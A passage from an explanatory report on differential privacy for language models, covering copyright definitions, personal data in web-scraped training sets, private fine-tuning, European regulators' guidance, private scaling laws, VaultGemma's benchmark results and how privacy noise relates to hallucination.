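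A small k that holds for every prompt does not solve the problem either, because a user can query the model many times. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and the real model flips a slightly biased coin whose direction of bias on prompt j depends on the j-th bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the biased coin can land on one side 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats prompt j ten thousand times can recover the bit with near certainty, and can rebuild the whole dataset by doing this for every bit. Near access-freeness does not limit the total leakage across queries, and it does not provide a privacy guarantee on the weights that would make such a limit unnecessary.

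The proofs use models that nobody would build on purpose, so they show that the definition is too weak, not that ordinary models would behave this way. Cohen also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators that use a version of the rejection method. Prompting with a training image's original caption produced an infringing copy 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised that to 13.64%, and with optimised prompts the attack succeeded 77.36% of the time. Their program differed from the published algorithm, so the original theorem does not strictly apply to it.

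### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran have argued that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. Their paper covers both differential privacy and near access-freeness. According to Cohen, they find such conditions too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

The conditions are too strict because they limit the influence of every work in the data, while copyright law lets anyone use works in the public domain, the facts and ideas in protected works, and some protected expression under fair use. They are also too lenient because a work's expression can occur in many training items. If a developer removes a novel from the data, its expression remains in quotations, reviews, parodies and pirated copies.

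Cohen agrees with both points but thinks nobody claims that the mathematical condition matches the law. On this view, the condition can still be useful if it is strict enough to prevent infringement. Making it too strict lowers quality somewhat, but making it too lenient defeats its purpose, so the problem of repeated expression has to be solved. This seems right for a developer who wants a safeguard, but it would not help a court decide whether a particular output infringes.

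Near access-freeness has a legal weakness too. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann point out that someone who copies a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Cohen accepts this and concludes that any protection must come from making similar outputs unlikely.

### The clean-room definition

Cohen's replacement borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. The definition compares a real setting, where a user works with a model trained on dataset D, to a clean-room setting, where the same user works with a model trained on D after the developer has removed every item that derives from a certain copyrighted work, including adaptations and excerpts.

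A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room, they have probability at most β of ending up with something substantially similar to the removed work or to any protected work from which nothing in D derives. This bound must hold whichever work the developer removes. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies a protected work in the real situation with probability at most κ. The definition covers the user's final product, after any number of prompts, so it closes the gap shown by the biased coin example. Someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition does not protect them.

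Differential privacy implies this property if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. Removing everything that derives from a work then removes at most one record, so D and the clean-room dataset are neighbours or identical. By post-processing, the probability of copying that work is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works from which something in the data derives, plus β for all other works, gives

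κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

The factor N makes the guarantee weak for large collections. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, a user who accepts a 10% risk when writing a wedding toast needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen's paper gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but these values do not follow from its formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Only 10⁻⁹ would be enough for the toast, and neither would be enough for the novel. Even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk, far more than the novelist accepts.

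The sum is pessimistic because it counts every work as a separate risk for every user. A photorealistic picture of a bird will never resemble *The Cat in the Hat*, so a better analysis could ignore most of the N works.

Web-scale data is far from golden, since even a single copy of a novel would fill many of VaultGemma's records. Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, but feasible, though expensive, to build one with tens of thousands of items. That is enough for fine-tuning. With 20,000 works, ε = 2 and a negligible δ, keeping the risk to 1% requires a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the range Cohen thinks a careful user can reach.

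Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for who pays when copying happens. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, and experts can verify whether it does.

A model fine-tuned on golden data is still built on the pretrained model, and the clean room contains that same pretrained model. If it has memorised a novel, a user in the clean room may receive a page of the novel without asking for it. Such a user no longer counts as blameless, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

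## Personal information on the web

Web pages contain a great deal of information about people, and whatever a base model memorises from them carries over into every model that developers build on it. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record, so it protects people only as far as records correspond to people, which they rarely do on the web.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images for training AI models. Its curators included a tool to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool missed real faces in at least 100 million images. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés.

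The data subject is the person a piece of data is about, and the uploader is the person who put it online. The subject may not know about the upload. Web pages rarely carry reliable author labels, and even if they did, a user-level guarantee would leave out a patient whose sister blogs about the illness. One page can also describe many people, as a list of court hearings does.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, distinguish between data from a person and data about a person, as McSherry did. They add that hiding who contributed the data is often a reasonable substitute for hiding whom it is about, because usually few people write about a truly sensitive fact.

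Their experiments partly support this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on human rights court cases, treating each sentence as a record, and used an automatic tagger to find names, places and other identifying details in the output. About four million tokens generated by the 774-million-parameter model contained 23% of the details in the training text without differential privacy, and 3% with ε = 8. When the training text was reviews of healthcare facilities, the share fell only from 13.6% to 6.5%. Details that occurred twice as often in the training text leaked about twice as often.

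### Secrets without boundaries

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that labels alone would not solve the problem, because private information in ordinary language lacks the definite boundaries of a record. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie in another conversation. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. Deleting that whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

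Whether a disclosure violates someone's privacy also depends on its context. Brown and colleagues rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes the sharing of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. Someone who texts a crisis helpline expects the counsellor to call an ambulance if necessary, but does not expect the helpline to give the conversation to a company for training customer-service software, which the American service Crisis Text Line admitted to doing.

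A secret does not stop being one once a fixed number of people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, for over a year before they published anything. Under group privacy, however, the differential privacy guarantee weakens with each additional record that contains the same fact.

A larger privacy unit would solve part of this. Suppose Alice announces her divorce in a group chat with five friends. She writes three messages about it, and the friends write 20 replies that refer to it, at least one each. Bob, one of the friends, then sends a single message about it to Charlie, who is outside the group. A company trains a model on all its users' messages with ε = 1 and δ = 0 under replace-one adjacency. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that these messages are about a divorce or about something harmless.

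| What counts as one record | Records that would have to change | Most certain the observer can become |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 24 | practically 100% |
| Everything one person wrote | 6 | 99.8% |
| One whole conversation | 2 | 88% |
| Every conversation one person took part in | 1 (Bob's) | 73% |

The last row applies shared ownership, described earlier for emails. Bob took part in both conversations, so changing his record alone removes every mention of the divorce. A larger unit protects against repetition within a group of people the company can identify, but keeping the same ε then requires more noise or more data. The protection weakens as the news spreads. If Charlie tells Dana, no single person took part in all three conversations, and the limit rises to 88% again.

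The last row also depends on the company knowing who took part in each conversation. Someone who took part in none has no record. Brown and colleagues found an example in the Enron emails, where an employee sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife.

Scraped pages have no list of participants, so a developer would need some other large unit. The developer could count a whole website as one record, which would cover everything forum members wrote about each other there. But then all of Wikipedia would have no more influence on the model than a one-page blog, and a fact that has spread to other sites would still be exposed.

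Brown and colleagues accept that people are better off when developers train with differential privacy, and that actual leakage is probably well below the proven limit, but they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving". They also doubt that users can give meaningful consent, since other people hold the same information and would have to agree. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text whose authors meant it for the general public. A person could then adapt such a model to private messages on their own device, for their own use.

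People keep secrets by judging when to speak, and Brown and colleagues thought language models could not do this. They based this partly on how badly chatbots of the time responded to users who mentioned suicide or harassment. Models have become much better at following a conversation since 2022, so a hosted chatbot might now decline to repeat a secret from its training data. That would not protect the secret once the weights are public, because an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing.

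The objection is convincing against a broad promise of privacy, but it is a weaker reason to avoid differential privacy. Every alternative that relies on recognising secrets must first determine from context what is secret, whereas differential privacy sets a definite limit on each record's influence on the trained model, whatever the record means.

### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Developers who want a capable private model usually start with a base model that someone trained on web data without differential privacy, and then fine-tune it privately on sensitive data. If w₀ stands for the base model's weights and D for the sensitive data, the guarantee is

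Pr[M(w₀, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(w₀, D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all neighbouring datasets D and D′. The base weights are the same on both sides. The inequality therefore covers the records in D and sets no limit for the pages behind w₀, because removing one of those pages would change w₀ itself.

Suppose Maria, the chatbot user with diabetes from the earlier example, also wrote a public blog about her illness. If the company fine-tunes a web-trained model on its users' messages with a user-level ε of 1, the guarantee covers her messages but not her blog. It also doesn't cover private text that leaked onto the web before the base model was trained. This is why *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* fine-tuned only on Wikipedia articles from after 2020, which could not have been in the base model's training data.

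Developers accept these limits because pretraining improves accuracy so much. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, compare results on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The best private model trained from scratch got 39.4% right at ε = 8. A model pretrained on four billion web images got 86.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 1, about the same as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

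They still criticise the practice, arguing that scraped data is not public in the sense that privacy requires, that the usual tests overstate the benefit of pretraining, and that large models lead users to send their data to third parties.

### Whether scraped pages are public

Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that it has kept its promise, because the number came from the web data used to pretrain GPT-2. Peter had once included it in a report to the government. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can reproduce his contact details.

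Peter published the number himself, but other people whose words ended up in GPT-2's training data probably did not know they had been recorded. The data included the log of an online chat with several thousand messages about sensitive political topics. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to a public code site, and the coding assistant Copilot later gave the key to a stranger, who emptied the wallet.

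Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can spread personal information much further than the page where it first appeared. This is their answer to the objection that the harm comes from whoever put the information online, since anyone could already find it there. They compare it to doxing, in which someone collects another person's details and posts them in one place, doing harm even if every detail was already public. The AI agent described earlier, which identified forum users for a few dollars each, shows how cheap it has become to collect such details. A model can also preserve a page that its author has since deleted.

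Another reply is that companies only need to explain the guarantee better. Tramèr and colleagues doubt this would work, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and using a base model means also explaining that the data it was trained on has no protection. They worry that a leak from a supposedly private model would make people distrust differential privacy even where it covers all of an organisation's data, as in the US census.

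The case for treating text as public is stronger for works meant for everyone, such as encyclopedia articles, statutes and novels. Tramèr and colleagues themselves suggest pretraining on carefully chosen sources or on data whose owners have agreed to that use. Developers now have large collections to choose from, including the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text cited in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026). An open licence lets a developer copy the text, but the people it describes may still object. Such collections are much safer than a general scrape, though they still contain personal information.

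The other remedy is to train the base model privately too, as Google did with VaultGemma. If Peter's number occurred in only one training sequence, VaultGemma's guarantee would make a correct completion very unlikely. Tramèr and colleagues welcome private pretraining but point out that the unit of text it protects is too small. Earlier projects used a guarantee for single sentences, which is not enough unless the developer first removes every other reference to the same information. VaultGemma protects longer sequences, which reduces this problem but does not solve it.

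The two remedies work well together because choosing sources removes many pages that nobody meant for the public, and private training limits what the model learns from any that remain. A developer who does neither can accurately claim only that the model is private with respect to the fine-tuning data, and the company in the example should have told Peter that.

### Tests that resemble the pretraining data

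Researchers test private fine-tuning on datasets that stand in for sensitive data. Many used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes, after pretraining on ImageNet, which contains all ten categories. Tramèr and colleagues ask whether the model learned anything from the images treated as private. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web images and captions, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without any fine-tuning, and therefore with ε = 0. Some researchers treated ImageNet, which anyone can download for research, as the private data and a secret Google collection of web images as the public data.

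Real sensitive data may be quite different from web data. BASIC-L, an image model that did very well on ordinary photographs without fine-tuning, got only 59.6% right on a medical image test where guessing would get about 50%. If most sensitive tasks are like this, the published results make private fine-tuning look more useful than it is.

Later evidence is more favourable. In 2023 Berrada and co-authors pretrained on general images, fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays, and came reasonably close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues call this encouraging, but note that the experiment did not include private training from scratch for comparison, so it does not show how much the pretraining contributed. For text, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) concludes that general pretraining still seems to help when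 the private text is of a different kind. The paper also notes that pretraining helps most when the public data closely resembles the private data, which is also when it is hardest to believe that the public data is harmless.

Using newer articles, as the Wikipedia study did, ensures that the base model has not seen the same text, but it does not remove the overlap in style and subject matter that concerns Tramèr and colleagues.

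### Sending private data to a large model

Differential privacy does not hide the training data from the company that trains the model, or a user's prompts from the company that runs it. Private fine-tuning works best with large base models, and most phones and laptops cannot run the largest ones.

A hospital that needs a certain level of accuracy could fine-tune a small model without differential privacy and let doctors run it on their own computers. The doctors' questions would stay on those computers, but the model might reveal something about the patients in the training data. Or the hospital could fine-tune a large model with differential privacy and run it on a cloud service, which would protect those patients but send every doctor's question to another company. Tramèr and colleagues found that encryption methods that let a server compute on data it cannot read were several orders of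 magnitude too slow for large models. Secure hardware was faster but had its own weaknesses.

This objection is somewhat weaker now that small models have improved, which Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper. A one-billion-parameter model takes up about one gigabyte at one byte per weight, so a recent phone can run it. Training such a model on people's phones is much harder, and the most capable models still need a data centre.

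### How European regulators treat the question

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and not to anonymous information. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, addresses when a model counts as anonymous.

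If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if its developer collected the training data unlawfully. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type in.

The board rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because the weights may have absorbed information that someone can extract. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case and may demand more of a published model than of one that only a company's employees can access.

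In its opinion, the board gives differential privacy as an example of a technique that authorities should look for, but sets no value of ε and no privacy unit. It adds that the presence or absence of any single measure is not conclusive, and warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Measures that affect only a model's outputs may offer no protection against someone who has the weights.

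The phrase "any data subject" suits differential privacy, which protects every record, including the most exposed. But the law is concerned with the person the data is about, who may appear in many records. VaultGemma's guarantee would be strong evidence of anonymity for someone whose details appear on a single page, but weak evidence for someone described on 40 pages, and the developer would then have to rely on other measures and on testing.

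The board is closer to Tramèr and colleagues than to their critics on whether scraped text is public. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive categories of data, such as health and religion, except for data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to the opinion, data does not meet this test just because anyone can read it online. The person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make it accessible to the general public.

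In July 2026 the board adopted two further texts as drafts for public comment. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) confirms that the GDPR applies when scraped pages contain personal data, and notes that people are often unaware of the scraping. Private developers usually rely on their "legitimate interest" as the legal basis, which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. Measures against memorisation can count in the developer's favour. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that the board also wants developers to skip websites that clearly object, for instance through a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The UK's Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative models in October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the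 gap*, finds them broadly in line with the European ones, with differences over documentation and sensitive data.

The other draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), comes close to the definition of differential privacy. It updates advice from 2014 and was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The 2024 opinion tells authorities to use the board's most recent guidance on anonymisation when they assess a model, so the final version should affect AI developers too.

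The draft gives a test for whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data. The original dataset D and a copy D′ without any data relating to, say, John Smith are anonymised in the same way. If an inference about John Smith works equally well with each result, it comes from knowledge about the population at large and does not count against anonymity. Dwork and Roth drew the same distinction with the example of the smoker and the insurer.

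In this draft, the EDPB defines a record as everything that relates to one person, and under that definition D and D′ are neighbouring datasets. Unlike differential privacy, the board's test has no ε and examines particular inferences instead of every possible output. Its record is also much larger than a sequence, a document or even everything John Smith wrote, because it includes what other people wrote about him. To apply the test to a web-scale collection, a developer would have to find every such passage, including those that never mention his name.

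## What the guarantee costs in quality

If no single record can change a model much, the model cannot learn much from any single record. Suppose one training sequence gives the founding date of a village and no other text mentions it. VaultGemma's guarantee limits how much the model can learn about that date, just as it would for a phone number. The loss in quality therefore depends on how much useful knowledge occurs in only a few records.

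### Rare examples and accuracy

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that the loss in quality can be large. In many kinds of data, a few types of example are common and many are rare, and the rare ones together make up a large share of the total.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photographs, and there are 10,000 equally common species. On average, about 3,680 species will appear in exactly one training photograph, so about 37% of new photographs will show one of those species. A program that memorises the label of each species' single photograph can name many of these birds correctly. With ε = 2, if the program would name a species correctly one time in 10,000 without that photograph in its training data, it can do so at most 7.4 times in 10,000 with it, ignoring δ.

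Some examples that occur only once are worthless, such as a mislabelled photograph, but a program can't distinguish them from useful ones, such as the only photograph of a real species. Feldman concluded that a program has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy. Memorising a worthless example does little harm because few new photographs resemble it, but missing a useful one causes an error every time that species appears.

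The argument assumes that rare types reveal little about one another. That holds for the names of birds, but much less for grammar or common sense, which a model can learn from millions of different sentences. So private training should do the most damage to facts that don't follow from anything else.

### Predicting the loss of a private model

Developers of large models plan training runs with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small runs that predict the loss of a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that accounts for privacy noise, which ordinary scaling laws leave out.

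They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They did not choose values of ε in advance. Instead they varied the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, and so measures the noise on the average gradient. They tried 18 levels of noise, and none at all, for up to 128,000 steps. They then smoothed the results, extended each curve to longer runs with the formula

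L = E + A / T^α

where L is the loss, T is the number of steps and the other three numbers are fitted, and interpolated between the measured points. The result is a function that predicts loss from model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.

A developer who wants to use it starts from three budgets: an amount of computing power, a value of ε and a number of records. Computing power is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums a computer performs, and training takes roughly

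6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

The developer lists the combinations that fit the budget, uses a privacy accountant to find the noise each one needs, and picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss. This takes no further training, so the developer can repeat it for any ε.

### Smaller models and larger batches

In ordinary training, doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps makes little difference, up to a point. The total amount of text is what matters, and the usual advice is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Private training needs large batches to dilute the noise, and a larger model receives more noise.

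The best private model is therefore much smaller than the best ordinary one. For 10²² FLOPs, McKenna and colleagues put the best size at about 10⁸ parameters with privacy and 10¹⁰ without. For ε between 1 and 10, 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter usually worked well. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model that would follow the usual advice and use the same amount of computation, about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs by the formula above.

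| | VaultGemma | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | about 50 billion |
| Tokens processed | 53 trillion | about 1 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 53,000 | 20 |

Setting up private training like ordinary training wastes most of the computing power. McKenna and colleagues compared set-ups with a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs and ten million records. A 335-million-parameter model with a batch size of 1,295, close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend, did very badly at most values of ε. The best configuration from the new scaling laws for private training needed only a fifth of the computing power to match the best of the three standard set-ups they tried.

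Relaxing ε to any value that still gives useful protection does not restore the behaviour of training without noise. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter behaved more as it did at ε = 1 than as it does without noise.

Extra computing power also stops helping at some point. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss barely improved beyond about 10²⁰ FLOPs, which was enough for a model of 114 million parameters. While batches are a tiny fraction of the data, doubling the batch size nearly halves the noise-batch ratio. But as batches grow, each record takes part more often, so keeping the same ε requires a higher noise multiplier, which eventually cancels the gain. This happens at a batch size of roughly N × √(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps.

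For VaultGemma this comes to about 57 million sequences, more than 100 times the batch size Google used. If the rule holds at that scale, computing power limited VaultGemma more than data did, and more computation on the same text could have produced a better model at the same ε. If Google had protected whole websites or people instead of single sequences, the same 13 trillion tokens would have contained far fewer records, and data would have become the limit sooner.

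These laws assume that batch size affects the loss only through the noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues used a batch of 1,024 in every run and calculated the effect of larger batches. For VaultGemma, Google's engineers refined the method with separate runs of five different lengths. The final loss came within 1% of their prediction, according to *VaultGemma*, even though the model was larger than any in the first study. This is good evidence that developers can plan private training in advance, although the laws predict only loss, and a model with low loss can still get facts wrong.

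### VaultGemma's benchmark results

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, no options given) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
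| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest ending from four) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations, three options) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

The loss is largest on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma answers correctly just over a quarter as often as Gemma 3. Feldman's argument would predict this, since trivia questions ask for isolated facts. The gap is smallest on Social IQa, but neither model scores far above the 33% that guessing would give. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma scores 22 points below Gemma 3 and nine below GPT-2, even though the test asks how ordinary situations continue, which does not depend on rare facts. So the noise also weakens knowledge that is spread over a huge number of records.

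Google concluded that private training now produces models about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. The comparison covers quality but not training resources, since GPT-2 was trained on far less text. Gemma 3 is also an imperfect control because its training data and recipe differ from VaultGemma's. An exact control would be an ordinary model with VaultGemma's architecture, data and sequence length, but Google did not publish one.

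VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. None of the posts from December 2025 to October 2026 on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page announces a successor.

### False statements in generated text

Experiments in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* show that private models often hallucinate, meaning they write something false, instead of leaving out a fact they have not learned.

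The researchers gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the generated text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. A model's FactScore is the percentage of its claims that the real article supported. The researchers used 231 articles on science and 124 on AI, most of them recent, plus 250 random older articles.

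| Model | Science | AI | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.5 | 43.2 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.4 | 51.9 | 26.6 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.1 | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is the closest thing to a control because it learned from the same mixture of data, but it has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma scored below it on all three sets. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2's training ended before they existed. On AI, VaultGemma scored much higher than GPT-2, which could not have known most of the topics, so private training did teach VaultGemma a good deal about recent subjects.

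The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score on the AI articles from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to 33.8% at ε = 16, less than a fifth of the ordinary improvement, and did not improve it at ε = 8, where the score was 31.6%. GPT-J retained the facts it had learned before fine-tuning, as the scores of the private and ordinary versions did not differ significantly on the older articles.

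FactScore is a rough measure, because it counts a true claim as wrong if the article does not mention it. Llama's judgements about support also agreed only weakly to moderately with human readers' judgements. But the human readers reached the same overall conclusion. In the better half of a sample of AI articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16).

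The contrast is limited because the ordinary model also made things up. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google system for discovering algorithms, it described a tool for generating molecular structures, while the private models described a video game.

A private model's loss can also be misleading. In the experiments, the privately fine-tuned GPT-J often had a lower perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, on the science articles than the ordinary version, but it still wrote more false claims about the same topics.

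### How noise flattens the next-token distribution

When a model's predictions are uncertain, they spread probability over many possible next tokens, and more of it goes to wrong ones. A small experiment in the same paper shows how privacy noise causes this. The researchers made up 2,000 statements linking a person, a food and a place, out of 25,000 possible combinations, and treated them as true. They counted which word followed which in a sample of 200 statements, added Laplace noise to every count, replaced negative counts with zero and generated new statements from the adjusted counts.

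Suppose the sample mentions a person five times, always with pizza, and there are 24 other foods. Without noise, the model always follows this person's name with pizza. One statement can change three counts, so at ε = 3 the noise has a scale of 1. After negative values are set to zero, a count of zero becomes 0.5 on average. The 24 foods that never occurred with this person now total about 12, compared with 5 for pizza, and the probability of pizza falls to roughly 30%. Noise reduces accuracy most where there are many wrong options and little evidence for the right one. As the researchers increased the noise, the generated statements became steadily less accurate.

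DP-SGD adds noise to a language model's gradients rather than to a table of counts, but the fine-tuned GPT-J models showed a similar effect. The private models needed more tokens than the non-private one to cover 90% of the probability at each position, and the number rose as ε fell.

Raising the sampling temperature also flattens the distribution, but it keeps the most probable token ranked first, whereas noise can change the order. For articles from GPT-J's original training data, private fine-tuning mostly preserved the token ranking and had little effect on accuracy. For the new articles, the rankings shifted and false claims became more common.

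This supports the explanation but does not prove it. A model that has learned less about a topic will also be less certain about it, so the flat distribution could result from the missing knowledge and not be a separate cause of errors. The researchers also did not test whether training a model to admit when it does not know something would reduce the problem.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that, even without privacy, a calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often things are true) must hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model trained without privacy can hallucinate less often by being overconfident about facts it has seen, but privacy noise prevents such overconfidence about rare facts.

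### How often a fact has to occur

The last experiment in the paper tested how many times a fact must be repeated for the model to learn it. The researchers invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each one 1 to 60 times per epoch (one pass through the data). They trained the small GPT-2 model for 15 epochs with a batch size of 64, and counted facts as learned when the model gave the right answer an average probability of at least 50%.

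Without noise, a GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing, even with 60. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives a threshold of 7 repetitions in one sentence and 30 in another. A model that started from random weights needed 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any lower ε.

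The researchers conclude that models trained with meaningful guarantees will probably not learn most facts, but the experiment is weak evidence for that. Assuming the model was the smallest GPT-2, with about 85 million trained weights, the noise on the average gradient at ε = 13 was about 100 times as long as the clipping limit C, the maximum length of the signal. For VaultGemma the noise was about 0.04 C. GPT-2 therefore failed because its batches were tiny. At ε = 13, the group privacy bound for 60 records is too loose to usefully limit what a model can learn from them. VaultGemma did learn many facts at ε = 2.

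VaultGemma's settings allow a rough estimate of how many sequences a large run needs to learn a fact. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction adds up to a standard deviation of 0.614 C × √100,000, or about 194 C. An average sequence enters about 4.1 batches and adds a gradient of length at most C each time. About 47 sequences pushing the weights in exactly the same direction would therefore produce a signal as large as the noise. Most of a sequence's gradient concerns its other words, so the real number for a single fact is probably several times higher. Similar facts elsewhere in the data could lower it.

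The calculation agrees with the extraction results described earlier, where the passages VaultGemma reproduced probably occurred in many records.

### Private language generation in the limit

Theorists have asked whether privacy must reduce quality even with unlimited data and computing power. They use a 2024 model by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which a language is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, the generator must produce a new string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the secret language.

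Suppose the first language on the list contains every string of at least one letter, the second every string of at least two letters, and so on. After the generator has seen strings of 9, 7 and 12 letters, the opponent's language could be any of the first seven, so any new string of eight letters is safe. The generator never has to identify the language, which is why generation is possible for every countable list, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Identifying the language, a problem E. Mark Gold posed in 1967, is impossible for many such lists.

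Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, added the requirement that the generator's entire infinite sequence of outputs be ε-differentially private when one revealed string changes. They proved that generation is still possible under this requirement for every countable list of languages.

Their generator keeps a count, for each language, of the revealed strings that do not belong to it. A wrong language either collects many such strings or overlaps so much with the right one that including it does no harm. The generator looks at the counts only at steps 1, 64, 729 and so on, the sixth powers of 1, 2, 3. At the k-th look it reads k counts, each of which one string can change by at most 1, and adds Laplace noise of scale k³/ε₀, where ε₀ is a fixed number. That look costs

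k × ε₀/k³ = ε₀/k²

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so infinitely many looks at the private strings use a total privacy budget of only ε₀ × π²/6. Setting ε₀ = 6ε/π² makes this total exactly ε. Between looks, the generator draws strings from the overlap of the best-scoring languages without using the private strings. The private prediction systems described earlier run out of budget because they use private data for every token.

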